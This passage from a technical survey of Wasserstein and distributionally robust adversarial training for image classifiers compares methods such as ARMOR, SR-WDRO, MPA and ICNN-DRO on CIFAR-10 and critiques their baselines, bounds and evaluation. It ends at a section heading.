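*Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* reports a very different result for the main version of ADT, 45.80% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, more than three points below PGD-AT. It lists the same figure for a 200-step PGD attack. AutoAttack is usually stronger, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. Either way, no independent AutoAttack result confirms the original gains.

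The learned distribution also did hardly more damage than PGD to the PGD-trained model, although it used ten times as many gradients. If ADT helps, it is probably because the network trains on more varied perturbations, not more damaging ones.

### When a sampler becomes PGD with noise

The noise in the Langevin update becomes negligible at low temperature (small $\kappa$). Wang points out that at $\kappa=0$ the update is ordinary gradient ascent on the loss minus the transport penalty, which is the attack of Sinha and colleagues. ADT similarly reduces to gradient ascent on a single point as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, with the hyperbolic tangent in place of PGD's projection.

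Running only a few steps has much the same effect at any temperature. If the loss is roughly linear over the distance the chain covers, the noise barely changes the gradient, so the sample is the endpoint of noiseless gradient ascent plus Gaussian noise that does not depend on the loss. With $\tau=0.1$, seven steps cover 52% of the distance to the distribution's centre. The noise can influence the search only if the chain runs long enough to reach regions where the gradient differs, and moving between separate peaks may take far longer.

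With one particle, the Stein update has no other particles to average over or repel, so it reduces to projected gradient ascent, which is PGD with the gradient itself instead of its sign. The entropic strength then only rescales the step size, so a single particle still moves towards a local maximum even at $\kappa=10$, where the target density is almost uniform. Several particles can behave nearly the same way if they are so far apart that $k$ is close to zero.

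None of these experiments includes a PGD baseline with the same number of gradients and the same amount of noise, which would be needed to separate the effect of the distribution from that of added noise. The closest substitute is the ADT experiment that varied only the entropy weight.

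## Objectives that also reweight examples

A Wasserstein adversary can move training examples but cannot change each one's weight in the average loss. Several methods also let the adversary change these weights, within a budget measured by a divergence.

### Combining transport with a divergence

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, measure the change from $P$ to $Q$ in two stages. The adversary first reweights $P$ into an intermediate distribution $R$ and then transports $R$ to $Q$:

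$$D_c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_R\big\{\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)+W_c(R,Q)\big\}.$$

The adversary may choose any $Q$ with $D_c(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$. It can use the whole budget $\rho$ for transport by setting $R=P$, all of it for reweighting by setting $R=Q$, or divide it between the two.

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the budget, the adversary maximises $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)-\lambda\,W_c(R,Q)$. For a fixed $R$, the transport part is the same as before: each example moves to the point with the highest loss minus transport penalty. Let $\varphi_\lambda(x,y)$ be that maximum. The adversary then chooses $R$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}_R[\varphi_\lambda]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)$, which the log-exponential identity solves. The result is

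$$\sup_{Q:\,D_c(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi_\lambda(x,y)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

In the worst case, each training example has a weight proportional to $e^{\varphi_\lambda(x,y)/\lambda}$, so examples with a higher worst-case loss count more. The derivation also works for duplicated examples, so the loss can be that of TRADES or MART.

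Making reweighting more expensive brings back the earlier objectives. If the KL term costs $a$ times as much, the second term of the dual becomes

$$a\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\varphi_\lambda/(a\lambda)}\big],$$

which tends to $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]$ as $a$ grows. That limit is the ordinary Wasserstein dual, and with the capped cost it gives the PGD or TRADES loss. Birrell and Ebrahimi prove an equivalent limit for compact input spaces by scaling down the transport cost and the budget together.

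The derivations of TRADES and MART use a cost that is zero inside the $\varepsilon$-ball and infinite outside. Moving examples within the ball then uses none of the budget, which leaves all of it for reweighting. In the two-point example, suppose both losses start at zero. A pointwise adversary of radius 1 raises them to 3 and 1, for a mean of 2. With a KL budget of 0.13, the adversary can also change the weights from one half each to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the mean to 2.5.

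For small budgets, this objective is approximately the mean of the worst-case loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times its standard deviation across examples. Reweighting therefore penalises a model for being much less robust on some images than on others.

### Weights across examples or across perturbations

Entropic smoothing also uses exponential weights, but in a different place:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Entropic smoothing:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U_\varepsilon(x)}\,e^{\ell_\theta(x',y)/\kappa}\Big]\\
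\text{Reweighting:}\quad & \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac1\lambda\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell_\theta(x',y)\Big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

In the earlier example with losses of 0, 1 and 2 and a strength of 1, the weights were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Entropic smoothing applies these weights to the losses of three perturbations of one image, while reweighting applies them to the worst-case losses of three different images.

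The smoothed loss never exceeds the PGD loss. Reweighting keeps each image's maximum loss but gives more weight to the images with the highest loss, so the reweighted loss is never below the PGD loss and approaches it as $\lambda$ grows.

Reweighting is also much easier to compute, because the average inside the logarithm is over training images rather than a 3,072-dimensional ball. A batch gives a usable estimate, although the logarithm again makes it too low on average.

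### ARMOR

Birrell and Ebrahimi call their training method ARMOR. For each batch, it runs gradient ascent on the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost, starting from slightly noisy images. It then updates $\lambda$ and the network by gradient descent on the batch version of the dual. The logarithm weights the images automatically, so the KL version adds only one trainable parameter, $\lambda$.

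Other divergences produce other weights. An $\alpha$-divergence gives zero weight to images whose loss is below a threshold. The threshold changes during training, so an image with zero weight can get a positive weight again later.

The main experiments used a ResNet-18, with radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. ARMOR uses a soft transport cost in the PGD-AT rows and a hard ball in the others.

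| Data | Base method | Standard | UDR | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 42.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 48.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 39.3 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 46.7 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 44.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 |

Since ARMOR and standard TRADES allow the same perturbations, comparing them should isolate the effect of reweighting. ARMOR's robust accuracy is 2.7 points higher on CIFAR-10, at the same clean accuracy of 80.8%, and 3.2 points higher on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is one point lower. Adding reweighting to UDR-PGD improves robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

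But the comparison has two weaknesses. Birrell and Ebrahimi copied the baseline scores from Bui and colleagues, except for UDR-PGD, which they obtained with the published code. That model scored 48.4% on CIFAR-10, while Bui and colleagues had reported 44.8%. This difference is larger than ARMOR's gain over TRADES. ARMOR also trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples, which gives the clean loss extra weight, so reweighting is not the only change.

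Results on MNIST suggest that adding clean examples to the adversarial ones improves accuracy under attack. At a radius of 0.1, PGD training was 97.10% accurate under a 40-step attack. ARMOR with an $\alpha$-divergence reached 97.31% without the extra clean examples and 98.05% with them. The KL version reached 97.68% without them and 98.11% with them.

Birrell and Ebrahimi also varied the amount of reweighting on MNIST. They trained on $m$ times the reweighted loss plus $1-m$ times the unweighted loss, which keeps every image's weight at or above $(1-m)/n$. Both robust and clean performance fell significantly as $m$ approached zero. This is the clearest evidence that reweighting helps ARMOR, but MNIST is an easy data set and they did not repeat the test on CIFAR.

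### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a model's accuracy on perturbed test images falls while its accuracy on perturbed training images keeps improving. Rice and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020 and found that regularisation and data augmentation did no better than stopping training early.

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) offer a theoretical explanation of robust overfitting in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*. Any model fits its training sample better than a fresh one, and they prove that adversarial training adds a further positive term to this gap. They also point out that PGD training already minimizes a worst-case loss over distributions, so a distributional formulation alone doesn't prevent it. Their remedy, holistic robust (HR) training, applies a KL budget for sampling error to ordinary PGD examples.

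*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* combines this idea with the UDR attack in a method called statistically robust WDRO (SR-WDRO). Its adversary may choose any $Q$ for which some intermediate $R$ satisfies

$$W_p(P,R)\le\rho\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma.$$

Unlike ARMOR's, this adversary transports first and reweights second, with a separate budget for each. The divergence also takes its arguments in the opposite order, which allows $Q$ to contain examples that $R$ lacks. This suits sampling error, because test data contain images that are not in the training set. But it also makes the adversary very strong, since at the default $\gamma=0.1$ it can put 9.5% of the probability on the worst labelled input anywhere in the space.

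The training algorithm leaves out this power and only reweights the images in the batch:

1. Run the UDR attack on the batch and update $\lambda$.
2. Find the weights $p_i$ that maximise $\sum_i p_iL_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on perturbed image $i$, subject to $\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{1}{Np_i}\le\gamma$.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

The optimal weights are proportional to $1/(t-L_i)$ for some $t$ above the largest loss. For losses of 0, 1 and 2 and $\gamma=0.1$, the weights are 0.18, 0.28 and 0.54. ARMOR's exponential weights with the same KL budget would be 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53, so the direction of the divergence hardly affects the weights within a batch. Step 2 adds less than 1% to UDR's training time.

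### What the guarantees cover

SR-WDRO comes with a bound on the adversarial test loss. With $n$ training examples and a transport budget of $\varepsilon+\sigma$, the exact objective is at least the test loss under a pointwise attack of radius $\varepsilon$, for every network at once, with probability at least

$$1-e^{-n\gamma}\,(4/\delta)^{M}.$$

$M$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the input space. For $p=1$, $\delta$ is $\sigma$ divided by one plus the diameter of the space.

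The bound is not useful at the scale of the experiments. With 50,000 images, $\gamma=0.1$, $\sigma=2/255$ and a diameter of 1, $\delta$ is 1/255 and the probability is positive only if $M$ is below about 720. Images in the same ball of radius $\delta$ differ by at most 2/255 at every pixel, so covering the training images alone would take tens of thousands of balls. The paper defends the bound by arguing that CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26, but a grid of such balls in 26 dimensions would have more than $10^{50}$ cells. In addition, the bound applies to the exact objective, which is larger than the one the algorithm minimises.

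*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) proves that, for classification with suitably bounded and smooth losses, the lowest value of ARMOR's objective on a training sample approaches its lowest value on the true distribution as the sample grows. The error depends on the complexity of the model class. The theorem covers soft costs that penalise only movement beyond the ball. It applies to the exact worst case, not the one an attack finds.

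### Transport or reweighting

The SR-WDRO experiments include all four combinations of soft transport and reweighting. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | Soft transport | Reweighting | Clean | PGD, final | PGD, best | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | no | no | 84.80 | 45.16 | 52.91 | 41.62 |
| UDR-PGD | yes | no | 83.87 | 46.60 | 53.23 | 42.81 |
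| HR | no | yes | 83.95 | 47.32 | 51.23 | 41.99 |
| SR-WDRO | yes | yes | 83.34 | 48.58 | 51.95 | 44.06 |

At the end of training, reweighting adds about 2 points under PGD and soft transport adds about 1.3, whether or not the other is used. Reweighting also narrows the gap between the best and final checkpoints from 6.63 points for UDR-PGD to 3.36 for SR-WDRO.

About 40% of that narrowing comes from a lower peak rather than higher final accuracy. PGD-AT with early stopping reaches 52.91%, a point above SR-WDRO's best checkpoint and 4.3 points above its final one. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, SR-WDRO has the best final accuracy, 51.26%, but its peak of 53.87% is below PGD-AT's 55.64%. On CIFAR-100, its peak is 28.95%, against 29.37% for PGD-AT. With the TRADES loss, the peaks are nearly equal, 53.58% for SR-WDRO and 53.54% for ordinary TRADES. Reweighting thus reduces the accuracy lost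 by training too long, but early stopping still works better in these experiments.

Under AutoAttack, by contrast, reweighting alone gains 0.4 points, about as much as the spread between seeds, while soft transport alone gains 1.2 and the two together gain 2.4. Compared with a PGD-AT model interpolated to the same clean accuracy, as was done for UDR-PGD, HR gains nothing and SR-WDRO gains 1.5 points, while UDR-PGD gains 0.6. Reweighting seems to help against AutoAttack only when combined with soft transport. Reduced overfitting may again explain part of these gains.

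The reweighted models also lose more accuracy when AutoAttack replaces a 200-step PGD attack. Accuracy falls by 3.3 points for HR and 2.7 for SR-WDRO, compared with 1.2 for PGD-AT and 1.8 for UDR-PGD. Evaluating with the PGD attack, which is based on cross-entropy, therefore overstates the benefit of reweighting.

### Learnable weights for TRADES

An earlier reweighting method had the same problem. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, left the $\varepsilon$-ball unchanged and multiplied each example's loss by

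$$\exp\big(-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{margin}\big),\qquad \mathrm{margin}=[h_\theta(x')]_y-\max_{k\neq y}[h_\theta(x')]_k .$$

The margin is positive if the model classifies the perturbed image correctly. With $\alpha=2$, a confidently misclassified image can count up to 55 times as much as a confidently correct one. The weights are "learnable" only in the sense that they change with the model. They are not normalised and do not come from a divergence budget. (*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) later derived weights from a KL-regularised objective, and reports better robustness both on average and on the most vulnerable examples.)

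Zeng and colleagues add the weight to PGD-AT and TRADES, in both the PGD attack and the training loss. They also propose a test in which the attacker picks vulnerable images more often, according to the same exponential weights. The table gives accuracies for TRADES with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under 20-step attacks. The last two columns use the proposed test with $\alpha=1$.

| Training | Cross-entropy attack | Margin attack | Weighted test, cross-entropy | Weighted test, margin |
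|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.38 | 49.50 | 33.36 | 25.64 |
| Weighted, $\alpha=0.1$ | 54.10 | 50.34 | 34.03 | 26.14 |
| Weighted, $\alpha=1$ | 54.05 | 49.66 | 34.90 | 25.59 |
| Weighted, $\alpha=2$ | 54.10 | 48.95 | 36.36 | 25.70 |

Under the cross-entropy attack, the strongest weighting gains 0.7 points on the ordinary test and 3.0 on the weighted one. When the attack maximises a margin loss instead, the same weighting loses 0.6 points on the ordinary test and gains almost nothing on the weighted one. Only the weakest weighting, $\alpha=0.1$, keeps its gain on the ordinary test. But at that setting an image can count at most 22% more than another, so the gain may be variation between training runs.

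## Coordinated perturbations and a comparison of the methods

All the attacks described so far search for each image's perturbation separately. The images affect one another only through a shared multiplier or their weights in the loss. In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argued that separate searches waste some of the adversary's transport, and that coordinating the searches produces more robust classifiers. They also trained the same network with pointwise, penalised and entropic methods, a comparison found in few other papers.

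### Wasted transport

Their adversary has a penalty instead of a budget, and the ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance. The adversary moves each example $x_i$ to a target $x_i'$ that maximises $\ell_\theta(x')-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|^2$. If some examples exchange targets, the set of perturbed examples stays the same, and so does the total loss, but the distances can change. If an exchange lowers the total squared distance, the original targets were not optimal.

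The best adversary therefore satisfies

$$\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2\;\le\;\sum_i\|x_{\sigma(i)}'-x_i\|^2$$

for every permutation $\sigma$ of the examples. This property is cyclical monotonicity. For two examples it reduces to $\langle x_1'-x_2',\,x_1-x_2\rangle\ge 0$, and on a line it means that the targets keep the order of the original points.

The Monge gap measures how far a set of targets is from having this property:

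$$M=\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2-\min_\sigma\frac1n\sum_i\|x_{\sigma(i)}'-x_i\|^2 .$$

The second term is the transport cost between the original and perturbed data sets, so $M$ is the avoidable part of the adversary's average squared distance. The penalty is $\lambda$ per unit, so the adversary's value is at least $\lambda M$ below the best possible. The shortfall can be much larger, because the targets may be poor even when no exchange improves them.

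The argument assumes that all examples have the same loss function, so with fixed labels it covers only exchanges within a class. Suppose one class has a point at −1 with loss $6x$, and the other has a point at 1 with loss $-6x$, and $\lambda=1$. The best targets are 2 and −2, so the points cross, and exchanging their targets would lower both losses.

### Two points that trade sides

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example in the plane where separate gradient ascent wastes transport. The loss has two long, narrow hills, one of height 200 centred at (6, 2) and one of height 500 centred at (−6, −2). The data points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and $\lambda=3$.

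Each point climbs the hill whose ridge is closer. The first moves right to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower hill, and the second moves left to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. This reverses their left-right order, and the inner product in the two-point condition is about −4.3. The table compares this result with other choices of targets:

| Targets | Mean loss | Mean squared distance | Loss minus penalty |
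|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ascent | 313.7 | 18.3 | 258.8 |
| The same targets, exchanged | 313.7 | 14.0 | 271.7 |
| Both points at the second target | 468.5 | 21.7 | 403.5 |
| Best possible | 476.4 | 23.6 | 405.5 |

Separate ascent falls short by 146.7. Exchanging the targets recovers 12.9 of this, while sending both points to the better target recovers almost all of it. So even in an example designed to show wasted transport, the waste accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall, and the main cause is that the first point stops on the wrong hill.

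A weak adversary can also stall training. In a variant of the example, the loss depends on a single model parameter. With a suitable constant, the training gradient is exactly zero at the targets found by separate ascent, so the parameter never moves, although it is not at a minimum. Better targets give a nonzero gradient.

### Why a stronger penalty is not a solution

Under the concavity that Sinha and colleagues require, the penalised loss would have a single peak, which separate ascent would find. In the example, this concavity requires $\lambda$ to be at least about 223 instead of 3. The points then move by only about 0.18 and 0.44, compared with 3.3 and 5.1 before. The first point's loss rises from 34 to 47, whereas a loss of 484 was available at $\lambda = 3$.

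In general, if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no target is farther than $L/(2\lambda)$ from its starting point, so the adversary's reach shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

### Sharing perturbations across a batch

The first remedy, multi-start particle ascent (MPA), lets each image try the perturbed versions of the other images in its batch:

1. Collect the current version of every image in the batch. At the start, these are the clean images.
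2. Move each image to whichever of these candidates gives it the highest loss minus penalty. Several images may choose the same one.
3. Run several steps of gradient ascent from there.
4. Repeat for a few rounds and finish with one more reassignment.

In the two-point example, the first point starts with a loss of 34. At the second point's position the loss is 85.5 and the penalty for moving there is 24, which leaves 61.5. This is more than 34, so the first point moves there and then climbs toward the higher peak.

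After the final reassignment, no image would do better with another's target, which implies cyclical monotonicity within the batch. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that, for any $\lambda$, MPA's shortfall tends to zero as the batch grows if the data have a positive density everywhere. The proof relies on some other clean example lying close to each image's best target. The required batch size grows exponentially with the dimension, so the guarantee has no practical value for images.

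With a small batch, MPA can do worse than separate ascent, because the first reassignment may move an image away from a better peak. Running the ascent first would prevent this, but reassigning first gave a stronger adversary in the paper's experiments.

### A convex network as the adversary

The second remedy, ICNN-DRO, replaces the search with a network that maps every image to its perturbed version. The map is the gradient of a convex function $\psi$. Such a map is always cyclically monotone, because convexity gives

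$$\psi(x_{\sigma(i)})\;\ge\;\psi(x_i)+\langle\nabla\psi(x_i),\,x_{\sigma(i)}-x_i\rangle .$$

Summing over $i$ cancels the values of $\psi$ and leaves a condition equivalent to the one above. Conversely, every cyclically monotone map comes from some convex function, so this restriction excludes only maps that use more transport than needed to reach the same perturbed distribution.

An input-convex neural network (ICNN) represents $\psi$. The weights between its hidden layers are positive and its activation functions are convex and never decrease, which keeps the output convex in the input. The last layer adds a quadratic term, so the perturbed image is

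$$T(x)=\nabla\phi(x)+(D+A^\top A)\,x+w,$$

where $\phi$ is the hidden layers' contribution, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries and $w$ is a constant shift. The number of rows in $A$, called the readout rank, limits how many directions the term $A^\top A\,x$ can use.

For each batch, training takes 20 gradient steps on the adversary's weights and then one on the classifier's. The adversary's weights carry over from one batch to the next, whereas the other attacks start from scratch on each batch.

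### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 200 epochs and then for 50 more with each method, using $\lambda=30$ for the penalised methods. The Sinkhorn method drew eight Langevin samples per image, because the multilevel estimator was too noisy in this many dimensions. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao sampling used 32 interacting particles per image. Another baseline replaced the convex network with an unconstrained one of the same depth and width.

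The test attacks had a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The run times are in seconds, on four A100 GPUs.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | – |
| Pointwise | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 659 |
| Penalised ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 6,396 |
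| Unconstrained network | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 11,051 |
| Batch sharing (MPA) | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 3,612 |
| Convex network (ICNN-DRO) | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 4,037 |

Entropic smoothing brought no clear gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, the Sinkhorn model scored 0.65 points below the pointwise model and took over nine times as long to train. The Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao model scored 0.11 points above the pointwise model, and its clean accuracy was a point higher. The Sinkhorn and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao models beat penalised ascent by 0.75 and 1.51 points respectively. With one run per method and a standard error of about half a point on each score, most of these differences could be noise.

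The two coordinated methods gained 4.2 and 7.5 points over pointwise training and also had higher clean accuracy, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Part of their lead arises because their accuracy falls by only 0.8 and 0.4 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while the pointwise model's falls by 3.1. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues take the small drop as evidence that the robustness is genuine. They also state that ICNN-DRO trains faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but penalised ascent took a third of the time.

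### Whether coordination explains the gains

The images in this experiment are probably too far apart for coordination to matter. Suppose no image moves by more than 0.5 and all images are at least 1 apart. Each target is then at least 0.5 from every image but its own, so exchanging targets between images cannot reduce the total squared distance, and separate perturbations are already cyclically monotone. Two CIFAR-10 images are closer than 1 only if the root-mean-square difference between their pixel values is less than about 5 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is true only of near-duplicates.

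MPA's reassignments have the same problem. If two images differ by a tenth of the brightness range at each pixel, the squared distance between them is about 31, so moving one to the other incurs a penalty of about 920 at $\lambda=30$. By comparison, even a cross-entropy gain of 10 requires the true class's probability to fall from almost 1 to 0.00005. Under the published objective, MPA would therefore almost never assign one image's perturbation to another, and it would be nearly the same as penalised ascent.

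MPA also took 30 gradient steps, compared with 20 for penalised ascent, and used fixed step sizes instead of adaptive ones. These differences could account for its 5.6-point lead, and the experiment has no control that uses the same steps without reassignment.

With $\lambda=30$ and the published step size of 0.1, the penalty alone would multiply each displacement by −5 at every step, and the attack would diverge. The code may average the objective over the batch, which would make the steps smaller without making reassignment more favorable. If it instead averages the squared distance over pixels, the penalty of 920 becomes 0.3 and sharing is plausible. Counting how many images changed targets would show whether sharing occurs.

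The measured Monge gaps are also too small to explain much. Penalised ascent has an estimated gap of 0.0008, which at $\lambda=30$ corresponds to 0.024 units of loss, compared with 0.014 units for MPA. These estimates are upper bounds from a Sinkhorn approximation, so the true gaps may be smaller. The robustness ranking does not always follow the gap either. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao sampling had the largest gap, seven times that of penalised ascent, but was the more robust of the two.

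Two of the paper's experiments found differences in robustness that cyclical monotonicity does not explain. In a regression problem with one uncertain number, separate ascent is already monotone, yet MPA still did better. The paper attributes this to the extra starting points, which help examples escape weak local maxima. The other experiment trained classifiers against convex networks with different readout ranks. All of these adversaries are monotone by construction, but accuracy under PGD rose from 47.6% at rank 16 to 58.1% at rank 512. At rank 32 it was 52.4%, below the pointwise baseline.

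The readout rank matters so much because the quadratic term dominates the map. In tests at ranks 1 and 2, the hidden layers contributed only 7% and 9% as much as the quadratic term. If the same holds at rank 512, the adversary is close to a single linear transformation of the image. It would be surprising if training against such a transformation protected a classifier so well against attacks tailored to each image, so this result needs independent replication.

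The map seems to find weaknesses that several networks share. Perturbations from an adversary trained together with one ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of four other ResNet-18 models from 90–98% to 42–52%. The accuracy of the model trained with the adversary fell less, from 92% to 74%, so this training gave it considerable protection from these particular perturbations.

Making a monotone adversary stronger improves robustness further. Gradually lowering $\lambda$ from 60 to 30 raised ICNN-DRO's AutoAttack accuracy to 58.92%, about the same accuracy as it reached with 50 adversary steps per batch instead of 20. The unconstrained network's poor result is the best evidence for the convex design, but that network also lacked the quadratic term, so the lack of convexity may not be the only cause.

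Coordination is more plausible in problems with few dimensions, where the data points are close together. Another experiment trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart when the pole's mass and length are uncertain. With $\lambda=1$, the average episode in the original environment lasted 342 steps after penalised ascent, 570 after MPA and 829 after ICNN-DRO, out of a maximum of 1,000. The Sinkhorn controller averaged 246. MPA's estimated Monge gap was over 10,000 times smaller than that of penalised ascent, and ICNN-DRO's was smaller still. The two methods with the least waste were therefore also the two that performed best here.

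### How strong the pointwise baseline was

RobustBench provides an outside reference for the CIFAR-10 scores because it uses AutoAttack at the same Euclidean radius. The table shows two results from the comparison beside some of the entries listed in *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, including models by Ding and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues, and Sehwag and colleagues.

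| Model | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise baseline | ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 50.26 |
| ICNN-DRO | ResNet-18 | 91.41 | 57.71 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-28-4 | 88.02 | 66.09 |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | 88.67 | 67.68 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 90.83 | 69.24 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | 89.76 | 74.41 |
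| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |

The pointwise baseline is 17 points below Rice and colleagues' model, which has almost the same architecture and was trained with ordinary PGD and early stopping. The baseline's clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher, but a trade-off of that size cannot explain the gap. Engstrom and colleagues' model is better than the baseline on both measures, though its network is larger. Even ICNN-DRO is 8.4 points below Ding and colleagues' model, which has the lowest score of any adversarially trained entry in this category.

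Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues state that they did not aim to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline, and that their methods could be combined with the extra regularisation such pipelines use. This reasonably explains why they score below Sehwag and colleagues, who added synthetic images, and below the much larger network at the top of the list. But Rice and colleagues achieved their result without such additions, so something seems to have weakened the pointwise baseline.

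The training attack is a likely cause. PGD usually gives each step a fixed length, but this baseline multiplies the raw gradient by an adaptive step size. According to the appendix, that step size starts at 0.0002 and returns to it whenever the loss curves upwards along the last step. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so it curves upwards wherever the network is roughly linear. Twenty steps at 0.0002 would move an image by 0.004 times the gradient norm, so the image would reach the edge of the ball only if that norm were at least 125.

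The appendix also states that the pointwise baseline and penalised ascent differ only in the projection onto the ball. If the pointwise attack kept the penalty, the penalty for moving an image by 0.5 would be 7.5 units of loss, so few images would move that far. The two models are indeed very similar, with clean accuracies of 90.05% and 90.08%. On either reading, the baseline was trained on weaker attacks than those in standard PGD training at radius 0.5.

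Unequal tuning may have widened the gap. The authors searched over step sizes for all methods, including the baselines, but they also report 22 designs of the convex adversary, with accuracies under PGD ranging from 43% to 58%. The description of the experiment doesn't mention early stopping, and the table doesn't show the spread over seeds.

The scores for robustness to blur, noise and other corruptions are also hard to interpret. MPA has the highest average, 83.2%, and ICNN-DRO scores 82.8%, but ordinary training scores 81.9% in the same experiment. Croce and colleagues list 73.5% for an ordinarily trained WideResNet with higher clean accuracy, and 85.0% for a PreActResNet-18 trained with Gaussian noise, which needs no transport.

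The comparison therefore ranks the methods under one training setup, but cannot show whether either coordinated method improves on well-tuned PGD training. A direct test would start from a recipe that reproduces Rice and colleagues' 67.7% and change only the adversary.

### A comparison with TRADES and MART

The CIFAR-10 comparison also leaves out TRADES and MART. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) compares both, along with PGD-AT, to PAT, a method that weights perturbations instead of training only on the worst one. The paper mainly measures probabilistic robustness, or how often a classifier stays correct across the possible perturbations of an image. PAT scored higher on this measure than all the baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two network architectures, and its advantage grew with the size of the perturbations.

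Under PGD and C&W attacks, however, PAT was slightly less accurate than unweighted adversarial training. The paper attributes this to PAT's weights, which reduce the influence of extreme perturbations. By contrast, ARMOR and SR-WDRO give the most weight to the images with the highest losses.

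## Whether a lower Wasserstein risk means higher robust accuracy

All the training methods above minimise a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, but researchers compare the trained classifiers by accuracy. The Wasserstein risk is the largest expected loss within a Wasserstein budget, and the robust error is the largest error rate within the same budget. Lowering the Wasserstein risk does not necessarily lower the robust error, even if the adversary solves its problem exactly. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves this and proposes an attack that targets the robust error directly.

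### Which losses preserve the ranking

Suppose a loss $\ell(y,s)$ depends on the label $y$ and the classifier's scores $s$. Le and colleagues look for losses that rank any two classifiers in the same order as the robust error, for every finite data set and every budget. Their first theorem is that a loss does this if and only if

$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1\{s\text{ is wrong for }y\},\qquad a>0.$$

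The loss must be a positive multiple of the error indicator plus a constant that may depend on the label.

The "if" direction has a short proof. The adversary cannot change labels, so the constants $b_y$ add the same amount to the expected loss whatever it does, and the Wasserstein risk is $a$ times the robust error plus a fixed number. The "only if" direction is the problem, because it excludes every loss with a useful gradient.

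Cross-entropy fails because it can assign different losses to predictions that are all correct. Doubling all of a network's logits changes no prediction, so the robust error stays the same at every budget, but the cross-entropy changes.

A classifier with a lower Wasserstein risk can also have lower robust accuracy. Suppose a problem has ten classes and every image in the data set has the same label. One classifier always gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others about 0.099, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another always gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so it is always wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Neither output depends on the input, so moving the images has no effect, and these cross-entropies are also the Wasserstein risks for every budget and every order $p$.

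The example applies beyond plain cross-entropy. The TRADES penalty is zero for a prediction that never changes, so the TRADES losses are also 2.21 and 0.71. MART also ranks the wrong classifier first, and entropic smoothing does not change a constant loss.

### Lower risk with almost total robust error

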